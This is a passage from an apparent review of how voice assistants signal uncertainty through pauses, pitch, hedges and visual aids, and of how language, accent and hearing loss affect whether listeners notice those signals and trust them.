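Adding a second channel to speech has drawbacks that don't show up in an online study. Someone cooking or driving can't look at a phone, and Kang and Rau found that older adults may be wary of opening a link. Pictures can also cause problems. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, 11% of participants disliked the graph without a scale or found it confusing, and listeners rated the forecasts almost a full point lower than those in the earlier experiment, who had only the voice.

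### Listeners who mishear the doubt

People who hear a hesitation may think that something has broken, because synthetic speech also stops and drags on a poor connection and people take a long silence from a machine as a fault. But in Stokes and colleagues' pilot studies, people perceived recordings with small delays much like recordings with none. The pause therefore has to be long enough to notice but too short to seem like a dropped connection, and the right length may differ between listeners. Starting the sentence before pausing should help by showing that the assistant is still there, and so should putting the doubt into words.

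The usual gap before an answer is much longer in Danish than in Japanese, so a pause that suggests doubt in one language may be ordinary in another. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so a voice can't use pitch as freely to sound unsure. Translating hedges is risky too, because English speakers interpret "possible" loosely. Kim and colleagues recruited only people in the United States and warn that people elsewhere may interpret uncertainty differently.

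An accent may affect trust more than a spoken signal of doubt does. Stokes and colleagues also played their forecasts to 90 more people in British, Indian and Kenyan accents and a child's voice. Both Indian voices and the Kenyan woman's voice scored lower for clarity, accuracy and usefulness than the British and American ones, but the Kenyan man's voice, the fastest of all, did not. The researchers ran no significance tests on these results and call them exploratory. If they hold up, some listeners would trust an assistant less because of its accent and then discount a justified warning.

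Nuclear inspectors face most of these problems at once. Coram and colleagues write that a voice assistant would have to work in conditions such as loud workplaces, protective equipment, jet lag and the use of a second language, but their participants sat at their own computers and spoke fluent English.

Hearing loss makes subtle signals harder to notice. Many participants in the pilot study did not treat a 10% change in pitch as meaningful, and people who hear poorly are even less likely to notice a 5% change. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high frequencies first, so a high warning tone may be inaudible to older people, who take the most medicines. People with hearing loss could read the details on a phone, but a blind user would need the phone to read them aloud, which brings back the problem of a single stream of sound. The signal both groups could use is a plain sentence that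 the assistant repeats on request.
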